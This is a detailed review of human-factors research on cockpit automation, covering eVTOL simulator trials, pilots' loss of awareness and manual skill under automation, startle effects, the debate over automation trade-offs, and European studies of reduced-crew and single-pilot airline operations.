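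NASA included other traffic to test whether pilots had attention to spare. In some scenarios the pilot had to avoid a slow aircraft ahead, an aircraft departing slowly or one taxiing to the landing pad. Monk and colleagues conclude that looking away from the outside view made pilots more prone to losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than is safe. They also mention close calls with aircraft on the landing area, and suggest that these happened partly because pilots seldom used the chin windows, which give a view down past the pilot's feet.

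The pilots with more help had lighter workloads and landed better, but they were more likely to miss traffic. A low Bedford rating means a pilot has capacity for another task, though the pilot may use it to watch the map. A designer who relied on workload ratings and touchdown precision would choose fixed-point slowing without discovering the greater risk of missing traffic.

These results do not show how large the danger is. Monk and colleagues do not give the number of losses of separation or compare it across the three levels of help. Of the 420 runs in their data, 109 had a planned conflict or ended early because the pilot expected one. If those 109 runs were spread evenly over the three levels of help and three kinds of conflict, each combination would have about 12, too few to compare rare events reliably. Villa, Feary and colleagues examine the traffic scenarios in a companion paper,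 *Simulator Evaluations of Increasing Automation in an eVTOL Vehicle*, dated 2026 in the publication list on NASA's *Kevin Monk* page.

The test conditions could have biased the traffic results in either direction. The researchers told pilots to expect traffic and set the flights over a desert air base, where aircraft are easier to see than over a city. Both would have helped the pilots. However, pilots said the simulator made it hard to judge the distance to other aircraft, which could have caused close calls that would not happen in a real cockpit.

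### Who the pilots were

NASA recruited people who evaluate eVTOL aircraft, eight from government regulators and three from manufacturers, because no eVTOL airline pilots existed. These evaluators are good at finding faults, but they may not fly as line pilots would.

A pilot's background affected where they looked more than the level of help did. The five test pilots in the eye-tracking data shifted their gaze to the front windows early in the approach. The other five relied mainly on the primary flight display, which shows speed, attitude and height, until they were about 250 feet from the landing zone. If line pilots resemble the second group, they may spend even less time looking for traffic than the NASA averages. But with only five people in each group, a few individuals could account for the difference.

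The study was also limited by having only one day of training. All the pilots said this was enough for the study, but some of those without much experience of vertical-landing aircraft found the test runs harder. Some helicopter pilots at first moved the controls the wrong way, because the controls in their own aircraft worked in the opposite direction. They could ask to repeat a run when this happened, and the researchers repeated about 1 per cent of runs. Repeating runs is reasonable when comparing levels of automation, but it removes a kind of error that could cause an accident in service. More practice might reduce such errors and also teach pilots to check the map less often.

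Most pilots thought the system could be acceptable for a flight test but not for use by operational pilots. They were uncomfortable with how little time they had to stabilise an approach. This was partly because NASA had deliberately set strict limits, so the pilots were not judging the automation alone.

For its next simulations, NASA planned to add quadcopter and tilt-wing aircraft, all phases of flight, and air traffic for pilots to avoid. NASA lists a 2026 paper by Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues on more highly automated flight in several types of eVTOL aircraft, which probably comes from the third study. Testing several aircraft should help separate the effects of automation from those specific to the lift-plus-cruise concept.

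### Novices, aeroplane pilots and helicopter pilots

NASA's evaluators could already fly, so their results cannot show whether automation would let less experienced people do the job. The US Air Force's training command addressed this more directly. *eVTOL Flight* (2023) explains that the command wanted to know whether automation reduces workload and training time and makes performance more consistent. The research company Aptima collected the data. According to HAI, a helicopter trade association, 83 people took part, half of them experienced aeroplane and helicopter pilots and half novices. They used two simulators, which were based on eVTOL aircraft from different manufacturers and had different amounts of automation.

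Aptima's Samantha Emerson told Aviation Today (2022) that the novices improved rapidly over two hours but did not reach the pilots' level. People learned faster in the more automated aircraft. Even with more conventional controls, they improved significantly in two hours, especially at taking off and following a route.

Performance in the hover varied much more. In the less automated simulator, helicopter pilots did better than aeroplane pilots, as one would expect, since aeroplane pilots have never had to hold an aircraft still. *Rotary-wing vs. Fixed-wing* (2024) compares 11 helicopter pilots with 28 aeroplane pilots on their last flight after about two hours of training. The helicopter pilots benefited from their experience of hovering and taking off vertically, but automation still improved their performance at both.

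These results support part of the case for simplified vehicle operations. Automation can replace some of a helicopter pilot's handling skill, and it is most needed in the hover. But the two simulators represented different aircraft, so the advantage of the more automated one may have come partly from a more stable design or a clearer display. The novices improved rapidly over two hours, but this does not show how much more training they would have needed to catch up, or how much they would remember a month later.

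The comparison also covered routine takeoff, hovering, route-following and landing. A licence also has to cover automation failures. *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of Augmented Control Modes and Mode Reversions* (Horn, Musso and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of failure in another lift-plus-cruise aircraft. Its hover mode let the pilot command a speed over the ground and held position when the pilot let go of the stick. Handling was at Level 1 with this mode working, but fell to Level 2 when a fault made the aircraft revert to a more basic mode.

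A Level 2 aircraft is still flyable, so the reversion did not by itself make a safe landing impossible. But the pilot must work harder while finding out what has failed. An experienced helicopter pilot could draw on years of experience hovering with less help. A novice who had learned only in the automated mode would be flying a less forgiving aircraft for the first time, possibly a few metres above a landing pad.

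## Experiments on monitoring, manual skill and taking over

When automation fails or cannot handle a situation, the pilot must detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. Handling tests mostly measure the last step, because a test pilot usually knows what the task is. A pilot who has been monitoring for an hour may spend most of the available time on the first three.

### The time budget

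A takeover can succeed only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action ≤ time available.

Action includes the time the aircraft takes to respond, for example while slow lifting rotors speed up.

If the air taxi described earlier slows automatically instead, from 70 knots at 2.5 knots per second, it stops in still air after 28 seconds and about 1,650 feet (500 metres). It covers about three-quarters of that distance in the first 14 seconds, after which it is still flying at 35 knots with only about 410 feet left. In the system that Lombaerts and colleagues tested, a separate hover mode takes over at 10 knots, when the aircraft is four seconds and about 34 feet from its stopping point.

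Now suppose that the automation silently stops slowing the aircraft at the 14-second mark. At a constant 35 knots, the aircraft will reach the pad in seven seconds instead of 14. If the pilot starts slowing it by hand after a delay of *t* seconds, stopping at the pad requires a rate of

2.5 ÷ (1 − *t*/7) knots per second.

| Pilot's total delay | Distance left | Slowing needed | Force on the passengers |
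|---|---|---|---|
| None | 410 feet | 2.5 knots per second | 0.13 g |
| 2 seconds | 300 feet | 3.5 knots per second | 0.18 g |
| 4 seconds | 180 feet | 5.8 knots per second | 0.31 g |
| 6 seconds | 60 feet | 17.5 knots per second | 0.92 g |

A four-second delay already takes the aircraft past the 0.3 g that NASA counted as adequate for comfort, and the approval of the 737 MAX allowed pilots four seconds to respond to MCAS. The pilot could go around, which demands less precision than trying to stop, but would still have to realise in time that something was wrong.

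Few experiments put a duration on every step. Several do show what makes a step take longer, or makes it fail.

### Out of the loop

People who have been supervising a machine often struggle to take over its task when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, could make the decisions. When the expert system failed, participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Participants had the most trouble after full automation, less after partial automation, and the least after doing the task by hand.

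Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the alternatives and remember why one is better, whereas someone watching a computer choose can read the same information without using it. If they are right, making pilots look at a display more often will not fully solve the problem.

Participants in this kind of laboratory experiment are usually students who have just learned the task, so their delays in seconds are a poor guide to those of airline crews. The finding is more useful as a prediction that pilots will be worse at diagnosing problems and deciding what to do, even when they are watching.

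### What pilots think about while monitoring

Automation is supposed to free pilots to think ahead. Casner and Schooler (2014) tested whether they do in *Thoughts in Flight* by having 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulated arrival into New York. The pilots could let the flight management computer plan the descent, or set each altitude and speed themselves on the autopilot panel. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about, and they answered with one of three numbers. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

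| Who managed the descent | The task at hand | The flight more broadly, such as planning ahead | Something unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, by setting targets (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Computer (120 answers) | 27% | 56% | 18% |

The pilots thought ahead more with more automation, but their minds wandered about equally often at both levels. How the flight was going mattered more. Unrelated thoughts made up 21 per cent of answers when the aircraft was on course to meet its altitude and speed restrictions, and 7 per cent when it was about to miss one. The share was highest, at 25 per cent, when nobody was operating the automation's controls.

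The pilots chose the level of automation themselves, and some may have taken over the descent because it was going badly. Also, only 24 answers came from the lower level. In a later experiment, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) assigned the levels instead. Their pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 per cent when steering by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls), and 7 per cent when steering by hand without one.

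The two results are compatible, because the autopilot was flying at both levels of automation in the New York arrival. Using the autopilot to steer seems to let pilots' minds wander, and automating the descent planning as well seems to add little to this.

Casner and colleagues found no significant link between mind wandering and errors in course, speed or altitude while pilots were following an assigned route. The link appeared when the pilots had to navigate or work out a fault by themselves.

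### Which skills fade

The 16 pilots in that second experiment flew the Boeing 747-400 and averaged 17,844 flight hours. Casner and colleagues took away one kind of automation at a time to see whether the pilots could still do its work. A second pilot in the cockpit carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. All 16 had once trained to fly without an autopilot or flight director, though only two still practised it even occasionally. Flying the arrival this way, they strayed more than 10 knots from 15 per cent of their assigned speeds and more than 300 feet from 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes. With full automation the figures were 8 and 2 per cent, but the differences were not statistically significant. The pilots did worse when they had to break off a landing, which happens fast. In one of the two hand-flying conditions they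 missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

Navigation was worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to follow radio beacons and a printed chart, which none of them still practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next:

- Four set the wrong course for the final approach.
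- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
- Six then flew the wrong heading.

Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without a navigation error.

Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
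|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots nearly always detected the problem but had difficulty diagnosing it. Comparing altimeters did not guarantee a timely correction. Seven of the 11 pilots who compared them left their assigned altitude, as did all five who did not. With the false airspeed, 15 pilots eventually worked out what had failed, but the stall warning had gone off an average of 4.6 times. Half the pilots triggered it no more than twice, and the other half between four and 13 times. At the first warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

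This order of difficulty matters for the time budget. A designer who tested only whether pilots notice a fault would conclude that these pilots were nearly perfect.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, but some people may be more distractible and so worse at these tasks from the start. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure loss of skill directly. A 1971 experiment that they cite did measure it, in pilots who trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up, but their memory for procedures and their sense of position deteriorated badly.

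These findings are less reassuring for simplified vehicle operations than for airlines. Hand-flying skill lasts when a pilot has first learned it thoroughly, and Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if training emphasises it less. An air taxi pilot who has learned only the automated mode would have no well-practised hand-flying skill to retain.

### Startle and surprise

The pilots in these experiments knew that something would probably happen. In service, a failure usually comes after hundreds of uneventful flights.

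Startle is a fast, physical reaction to something intense or threatening. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, give the bang of a lightning strike as an example. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, and it lasts longer than startle. Either can occur without the other. An autopilot that quietly changes mode may surprise a pilot without startling them, and a loud alarm can startle a pilot who was expecting it.

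Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, proposed a model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. Startle raises stress, which can disrupt both thinking and control movements. Surprise adds mental work. A pilot interprets information through a "frame", a set of connected knowledge and procedures that fits the situation they believe they are in. If new information does not fit the frame, they have to find another one before they can remember the right procedure. Stress makes this harder.

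For example, a pilot who believes the aircraft is slowing normally towards a landing pad may see a high speed reading and blame a gust. The reading is correct, but the pilot does not act on it until they consider that the automation may have stopped working.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues tested the model on 20 airline pilots. The simulator caused a stall by removing 75 knots of airspeed in five seconds and trimming the nose up. Every pilot met this stall twice. Once, the researchers told the pilot that it would happen at a certain landmark. The other time, they said that the next part of the session was about motion illusions, and they asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

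The researchers scored four parts of the recovery: disconnecting the automatic throttle first, starting with a nose-down input, keeping the nose down enough to prevent further stall warnings, and using the trim to help. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall was unexpected. The pilots' ratings and physical measurements confirmed that they were mainly surprised and, to a lesser extent, startled.

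The pilots had practised eight recoveries earlier in the same session, four of them from stalls, so they knew the procedure, and fading skill cannot explain why they failed to apply it fully. In the surprise condition, the sickness scale also drew the pilot's eyes away from the instruments, so part of the effect may come from distraction. The combination of surprise and distraction is realistic for a monitoring pilot, who may well be looking at something else when a failure occurs.

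Training may help. Dolan (2018) describes a later experiment by Landman and other researchers in which pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios responded better to a surprise. This fits the 747 experiment, where pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better with the three faults than pilots who did not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

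### Better on ordinary days, worse after a failure

If automation improves normal flying but weakens the pilot's response to a failure, a designer has to trade one against the other. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base it on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

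The experiments covered tasks as different as process control and air traffic control, so the researchers could not average the scores. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied if their results did not differ significantly. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means that the result always rose with automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent direction.

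| As automation increased | Number of experiments | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also chooses the action, with figures of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This seems to support the advice of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to be more cautious about automating decisions than analysis. The hypothesis is promising, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the same team ran both.

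The results of individual experiments also conflicted. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), situation awareness and routine performance tended to improve with more automation, while workload went up. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

Because the meta-analysis uses ranks, it shows the direction of effects but not their size. A designer needs to know the size of both the benefit on an ordinary flight and the extra harm from a failure. If automation fails on one flight in 10,000, for example, it does more harm than good only if the extra harm from a failure is more than about 10,000 times the benefit on an ordinary flight.

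*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) also reports benefits from automation. Participants flew combat missions in a simulated Rafale fighter without help, with a simplified autopilot, and with a program that recommended when to hand over control. Average performance rose from 64 to 81 to 89 per cent, and reported workload fell from 14.4 to 13.4 to 12.6 on a 20-point scale. Participants also felt more alert with more help. But they all flew the conditions in the same order, with the most automated last, and the missions were almost identical, so practice may account for some of the gain. The paper reports no results from a failure of the automation, when the lumberjack effect would lead us to expect worse performance with more automation.

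### An objection from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the trade-off applies to professionals doing realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested it with licensed crews in a nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and sometimes a valve failed to close. More automation did not significantly worsen how the crews handled the failure, and their situation awareness improved. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

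Wickens and colleagues replied that, to test the trade-off, the researchers would have had to make the computer that guided the crew break down or give bad advice. Instead, a valve in the plant failed while the computer kept working. A tool that helps people manage faults should be expected to help in that situation.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at that moment. A pilot can know that altitude is critical during an approach without knowing the current altitude. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the model predicts. Wickens and colleagues add that the study did not measure routine performance and, with eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to detect a difference.

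The reply shows that the experiment did not test a failure of the automation. But the crews' results still matter for aviation, because many emergencies are like the ones they faced. When an engine fails or a landing pad is blocked, the automation may be working perfectly and can help the pilot cope. Designers should expect a broken aircraft and broken automation to have different effects, and should test both.

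Other nuclear results are inconclusive. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that with more automation, operators performed better and had less mental workload but lower situation awareness, as Wickens and colleagues would expect. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. They would rather build design principles from studies of real work. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists a series of nuclear experiments on automation that goes back to 1997.

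Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces. The 747 experiment shows that experienced pilots can have serious trouble without their automation, but it does not settle the question for cockpits because it had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers flying with less automation.

### Limits of attention and faults of design

A pilot may respond late because people cannot concentrate indefinitely on a machine that seldom fails, or because the machine did not show what it was doing. Endsley separates losing track of the system from not understanding how the automation works, and from the effects of changes in workload and displays. A better display can correct the faults of a bad one, but it may not help a pilot whose attention has wandered.

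A study at the Georgia Institute of Technology shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 non-pilots in a simulated aircraft that flew itself. Each participant identified ships along a coast, some of them hostile, and could redirect the aircraft by setting a new waypoint. In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern and the participant had to steer it around the hostile ships' weapons, while in the other, the automated pilot avoided the weapons by itself.

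The avoidance system used a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that limits how quickly the aircraft may approach a boundary. Let *h* be the distance to the edge of a ship's weapons range. The rule requires

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*,

where *k* is a constant that the designer chooses. If *k* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from the edge may close at up to 100 metres per second. At 100 metres it may close at only 10, and at the edge it may not close at all. Several times a second, the computer looks for the command closest to the planned one that obeys the rule for every ship. But when ships crowd together, avoiding one can mean approaching another, and sometimes no command obeys all the rules.

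Damage was negligible with or without the avoidance system when there were few ships. The system reduced damage and made results more consistent when there were many. The middle half of the teams' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, spanned 0.057 with the system and 0.163 without it. Missions took longer with the system. In the few cases where the computer found no acceptable command, it gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into weapons range and took damage unless the participants rerouted it.

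Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute these cases to over-reliance on the automation. That is partly fair, since an alert participant could have seen the danger on the map. But the computer detected that it had found no solution, and a designer could have made it raise an alarm. With a seven-second time budget, such an alarm could cut detection time to about a second.

The study's result on awareness is also hard to interpret, because participants answered different questions in the two versions. With many ships, 70.3 per cent of participants who did the avoiding themselves correctly said how many red targets had appeared, with some leeway for error. When the automation did the avoiding, 44.4 per cent correctly said which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may be a harder question. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station about equally often in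 both versions, so if their awareness really was worse with the automation, the reason was probably not that they had looked away. Participants also complained that the system was hard to understand. For instance, it displayed its route as straight lines when the aircraft flew wide curves.

The same caution applies to experiments with professional pilots. In the 747 experiment, pilots on the arrival missed 23 per cent of assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the automatic throttle on, and 15 per cent when they also controlled the throttle by hand. The difference was not significant, but Casner and colleagues suspect a problem with the automatic throttle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when it is used without the autopilot. The traffic conflicts in NASA's eVTOL study are also hard to interpret because the map display changed along with the automation.

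Researchers can separate the causes of poor performance by varying the display while leaving the automation unchanged. If a clear alert restores performance, the original design was at fault. If pilots notice the alert but still take too long to work out what has failed, the problem is their understanding or practice. Mind wandering looks more like a limit of attention, since pilots' minds wandered about equally often at both levels of automation in the New York arrival whenever things went well.

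### Giving the monitor something to do

One way to work with that limit is to have the pilot do part of the flying. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), a study from Hong Kong, tested this in cruise with 24 cadet pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. Each cadet flew once with full automation, once with the automatic thrust switched off and once by hand. When they controlled only the thrust, the cadets reacted significantly faster than with full automation, and recordings of their brain activity indicated that they were less drowsy and more focused. Their mental workload did not rise significantly.

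The result supports Endsley and Kiris's prediction that active involvement protects awareness. The experiment's reasoning also resembles SAFEdeck's, though the pilot's extra task here was routine speed control. The rise in workload was not statistically significant, but with only 24 participants it could still be real, and cadets may respond differently from captains with thousands of hours in cruise. Reacting is also only the first step in a takeover. The experiment does not show that controlling the thrust would help a pilot diagnose a false airspeed reading, or that the benefit would last through a ten-hour flight, where boredom and fatigue build up.

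*Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* (Reitsma, 2025, Delft University of Technology) takes the opposite approach and gives the routine work to the automation. On a conventional flight deck, the crew responds to a system failure by working through a checklist step by step. In Reitsma's concept, the pilot starts the procedure and the automation carries out the whole sequence. This saves time, but a pilot who has not performed the steps may know less about the aircraft's state and so plan the rest of the flight badly.

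Reitsma therefore gave the pilot more support with the flight plan. After a failure, pilots normally have to collect information about the aircraft, the weather and the available airports from several places and combine it themselves, and there may be nothing to remind them if they forget something. The Delft concept automates the collecting and much of the analysis, and leaves the decision to the pilot. For example, if a failure lengthens the landing distance, the system could show which runways are too short before the pilot chooses where to go. By the logic of the 2014 meta-analysis, this is safer than automating the decision as well, provided that pilots use the analysis in their own reasoning and do not simply accept it.

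Keeping a hand on the thrust may help a pilot notice a change sooner, while support with the flight plan helps with diagnosis and decisions that take minutes. If an air taxi stops slowing 410 feet from its landing pad, at 35 knots, the pilot has only seven seconds to notice and respond. Its designer would do better to provide an unmistakable alarm and a go-around that the pilot can start with one movement or that starts automatically.

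## Experiments with fewer pilots and with remote supervisors

In the Boeing 747 experiment on manual skills, the second pilot gave no advice. On an ordinary flight, that pilot would have compared the altimeters, questioned a wrong course and called out a falling airspeed. Extended minimum-crew operations would remove this help during cruise, and single-pilot operations would remove it for the whole flight.

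### What a second pilot does

On today's airliners, one pilot flies while the other monitors the flight, talks to controllers and reads checklists. Each also watches the other's health and alertness. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines what would happen to this work when one pilot is resting. The table lists the main functions and who or what might take them over.

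| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the other pilot's actions and decisions | Automatic checks, or the lone pilot's own checks | Software can check only predictable tasks, and people can miss their own mistakes |
| Shares the work | Text messages from controllers, automated procedures, or waking the resting pilot | The resting pilot needs time to wake up and catch up |
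| Notices when the other pilot is ill or drowsy, and takes over | Sensors, visits by cabin crew, and an autopilot that keeps the aircraft safe | Sensors and visitors may miss subtle problems |
| Gives a second opinion | Software that suggests airports, or staff on the ground | The lone pilot still has to judge the advice |
| Lets the other pilot go to the toilet | Shorter periods alone, or a redesigned cockpit | A lone pilot has to stay strapped in |

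Toilet breaks are a serious problem when one pilot flies alone. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, and the planned periods of flying alone last two to two and a half hours. A lone pilot who cannot wait has to wake a colleague, who may still be groggy when the first pilot leaves the controls.

Single-pilot operations need a more complete replacement for the second pilot because there is no colleague to wake. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, consider a backup on board, such as a flight attendant, an air marshal or a pilot travelling as a passenger. Airlines would have to train these people, keep them in practice and put one on every flight, including cargo flights that have no cabin crew.

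Automation could take over instead, but if the only pilot collapses, the aircraft would have to choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. Once it can do all that, the pilot mainly adds judgement in unforeseen situations. The rest of the job is monitoring, with the boredom and loss of awareness that earlier experiments found. The remaining option is a person on the ground, who might look after several flights.

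### NASA's comparison of crew sizes

*An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) reports a NASA and FAA experiment with eighteen airline crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The researchers compared normal two-pilot crews with reduced crews, in which one pilot was resting, and with pilots flying alone. The simulated failures included faulty airspeed readings, a hydraulic leak and a broken generator drive shaft.

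Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and they rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. Pilots in every crew arrangement still overcame the failures.

These results are compatible, because a pilot with no spare capacity can still land safely but would have trouble with one more problem. The experiment used a current cockpit, designed for two people, so it shows what happens when one pilot is removed and nothing else changes, which no manufacturer proposes. It is good evidence that the second pilot reduces workload, but it cannot show whether new equipment could do the same.

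### A risk framework for Europe

Aircraft manufacturers proposed both kinds of operation to EASA. The agency commissioned a research project, which the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led from 2022 to 2025. The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) ran the simulator experiments. The project's main question was whether extended minimum-crew operations could be as safe as having two pilots at work throughout the flight.

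The researchers first described how two pilots handle a flight today, dividing the work into coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with emergencies. They then went through 25 scenarios, from a routine handover to a bomb threat, and asked what would change if one pilot were resting. Their evidence came from literature reviews, interviews with industry, a pilot survey and two simulator experiments.

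A loss of cabin pressure shows how the method works. At 35,000 feet, people can typically still act for 15 to 30 seconds after a rapid loss of pressure. Two pilots at the controls put on their masks immediately, but a resting pilot has to wake up, understand the alarm and find the mask in that time. Zon and Roelen assume that a suitable aircraft would start its emergency descent automatically, but they could not establish whether a sleeping pilot would get the mask on in time.

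In other scenarios, the lone pilot has nobody to check their decisions. For example, the autopilot stays on while the pilot is alone, so an unexpected change of airspeed means that it has disconnected, failed or received a wrong setting. The pilot has to work out which and respond. Zon and Roelen conclude that equal safety would require a system or procedure that helps the pilot decide and then checks the decision.

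Similar conclusions recur across the 25 scenarios. The framework identifies what a replacement must do, but it does not estimate how often each scenario would end badly. Without those estimates, a designer cannot tell whether a benefit in one scenario, such as a better-rested pilot at landing, would outweigh a loss in another.

### Waking up to an engine fire

People think less clearly for a while after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Earlier research that the project reviewed found effects lasting up to 35 minutes. To allow for this, European guidance limits cockpit naps to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before the pilot may take control. Pilots would sleep longer under the new concept, and an emergency may not leave them 20 minutes to recover.

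Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, tested what a crew can do when one pilot has just woken up. They wanted ten crews to visit their Airbus A320 simulator twice, so they could compare each crew with itself. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews, and each came once. The researchers suggest that the location, the lack of payment and the political sensitivity of the subject kept others away.

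The pilots arrived at three in the morning after three or four hours' sleep. The simulated flight began at six. Half an hour later, the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat with a mask and earplugs, while the captain flew alone. Electrodes on the first officer's face recorded the sleep.

In two crews, the first officer had the full rest period of two and a half hours, including 20 minutes to wake up. In the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The two undisturbed crews faced the same closure and fire about 40 minutes after the rest period ended.

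| Average time after the fire warning, in minutes | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the engine's fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Released the first extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Released the second extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Cleared the fire warning | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The interrupted crews carried out the urgent steps about as fast as the others. They took longer to clear the warning, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step time-critical. They conclude that sleep inertia did not slow the crews in this scenario.

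That null result is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. With two crews in one group and three in the other, only a very large effect would have stood out from the differences between crews. In the interrupted group, the two first officers with usable sleep recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep, which tends to cause less inertia than deep sleep. The experiment also measured speed, but sleep inertia usually affects accuracy more, so a groggy pilot might press a button promptly and still choose the wrong airport.

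In one crew in the interrupted group, however, waking the first officer did not restore a two-pilot crew when it was needed. The first officer felt unfit to act, so the captain did both pilots' work and checked it himself. He succeeded, but reported that it took more effort.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The two captains who stayed alone for the full period also reported strong boredom. One captain suggested that a tired pilot who had been flying alone might be a bigger problem in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken.

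Nobody flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from that of a very early start. The captains also had to do without coffee and food, which they would normally use to stay alert. They avoided moving about or calling the cabin for fear of waking the first officer, whose bed was in the cockpit. A separate rest area would remove that problem, but the resting pilot would then take longer to return.

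The benefit of the sleep was uncertain too. The two first officers who rested undisturbed slept for 99 minutes on average. Up to 50 minutes after the rest period, one was clearly less tired than his captain and the other was just as tired as his. The advantage may have appeared after the simulation ended.

### A sick passenger and a double failure

A second experiment concentrated on decisions. In an engine fire, by contrast, a checklist tells even a tired crew what to do next. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine crews flew two scenarios each in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. This time the captain rested and the more junior pilot flew.

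The captains did not sleep. A researcher took them to a briefing room or coffee bar and brought them back two or three minutes after the flying pilot called. For 15 minutes after the call, the captain could watch and receive a briefing but could not act or join in decisions, a rule meant to imitate recovery from sleep.

In the medical scenario, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires felt dizzy and ten minutes later was unconscious. The passenger then seemed to recover, but finally needed a hospital urgently. Meanwhile the weather in Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. No rule specified when to wake the captain. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin, and five waited until a diversion was unavoidable.

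Niedermeier and Buch report that calling the captain early tended to reduce the flying pilot's workload, but the individual ratings only partly support this. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median mental demand before the captain returned to duty was 2.5 for pilots who called early and 4.2 for those who called late, though both groups averaged about 3.9. One early caller had the highest rating of all because his crew chose a nearby airport and had to descend steeply. The clearer advantage of calling early was that the captain was already there when the passenger's condition became critical.

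In the other scenario, the rule for calling the captain was clear. On a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated as the aircraft reached the North Atlantic, and the warning required the pilot to call the captain. All nine pilots did. As the captain sat down, a second hydraulic system lost its fluid, which left the aircraft dependent on an electrical backup. The flying pilot had to work through both failures while the captain watched.

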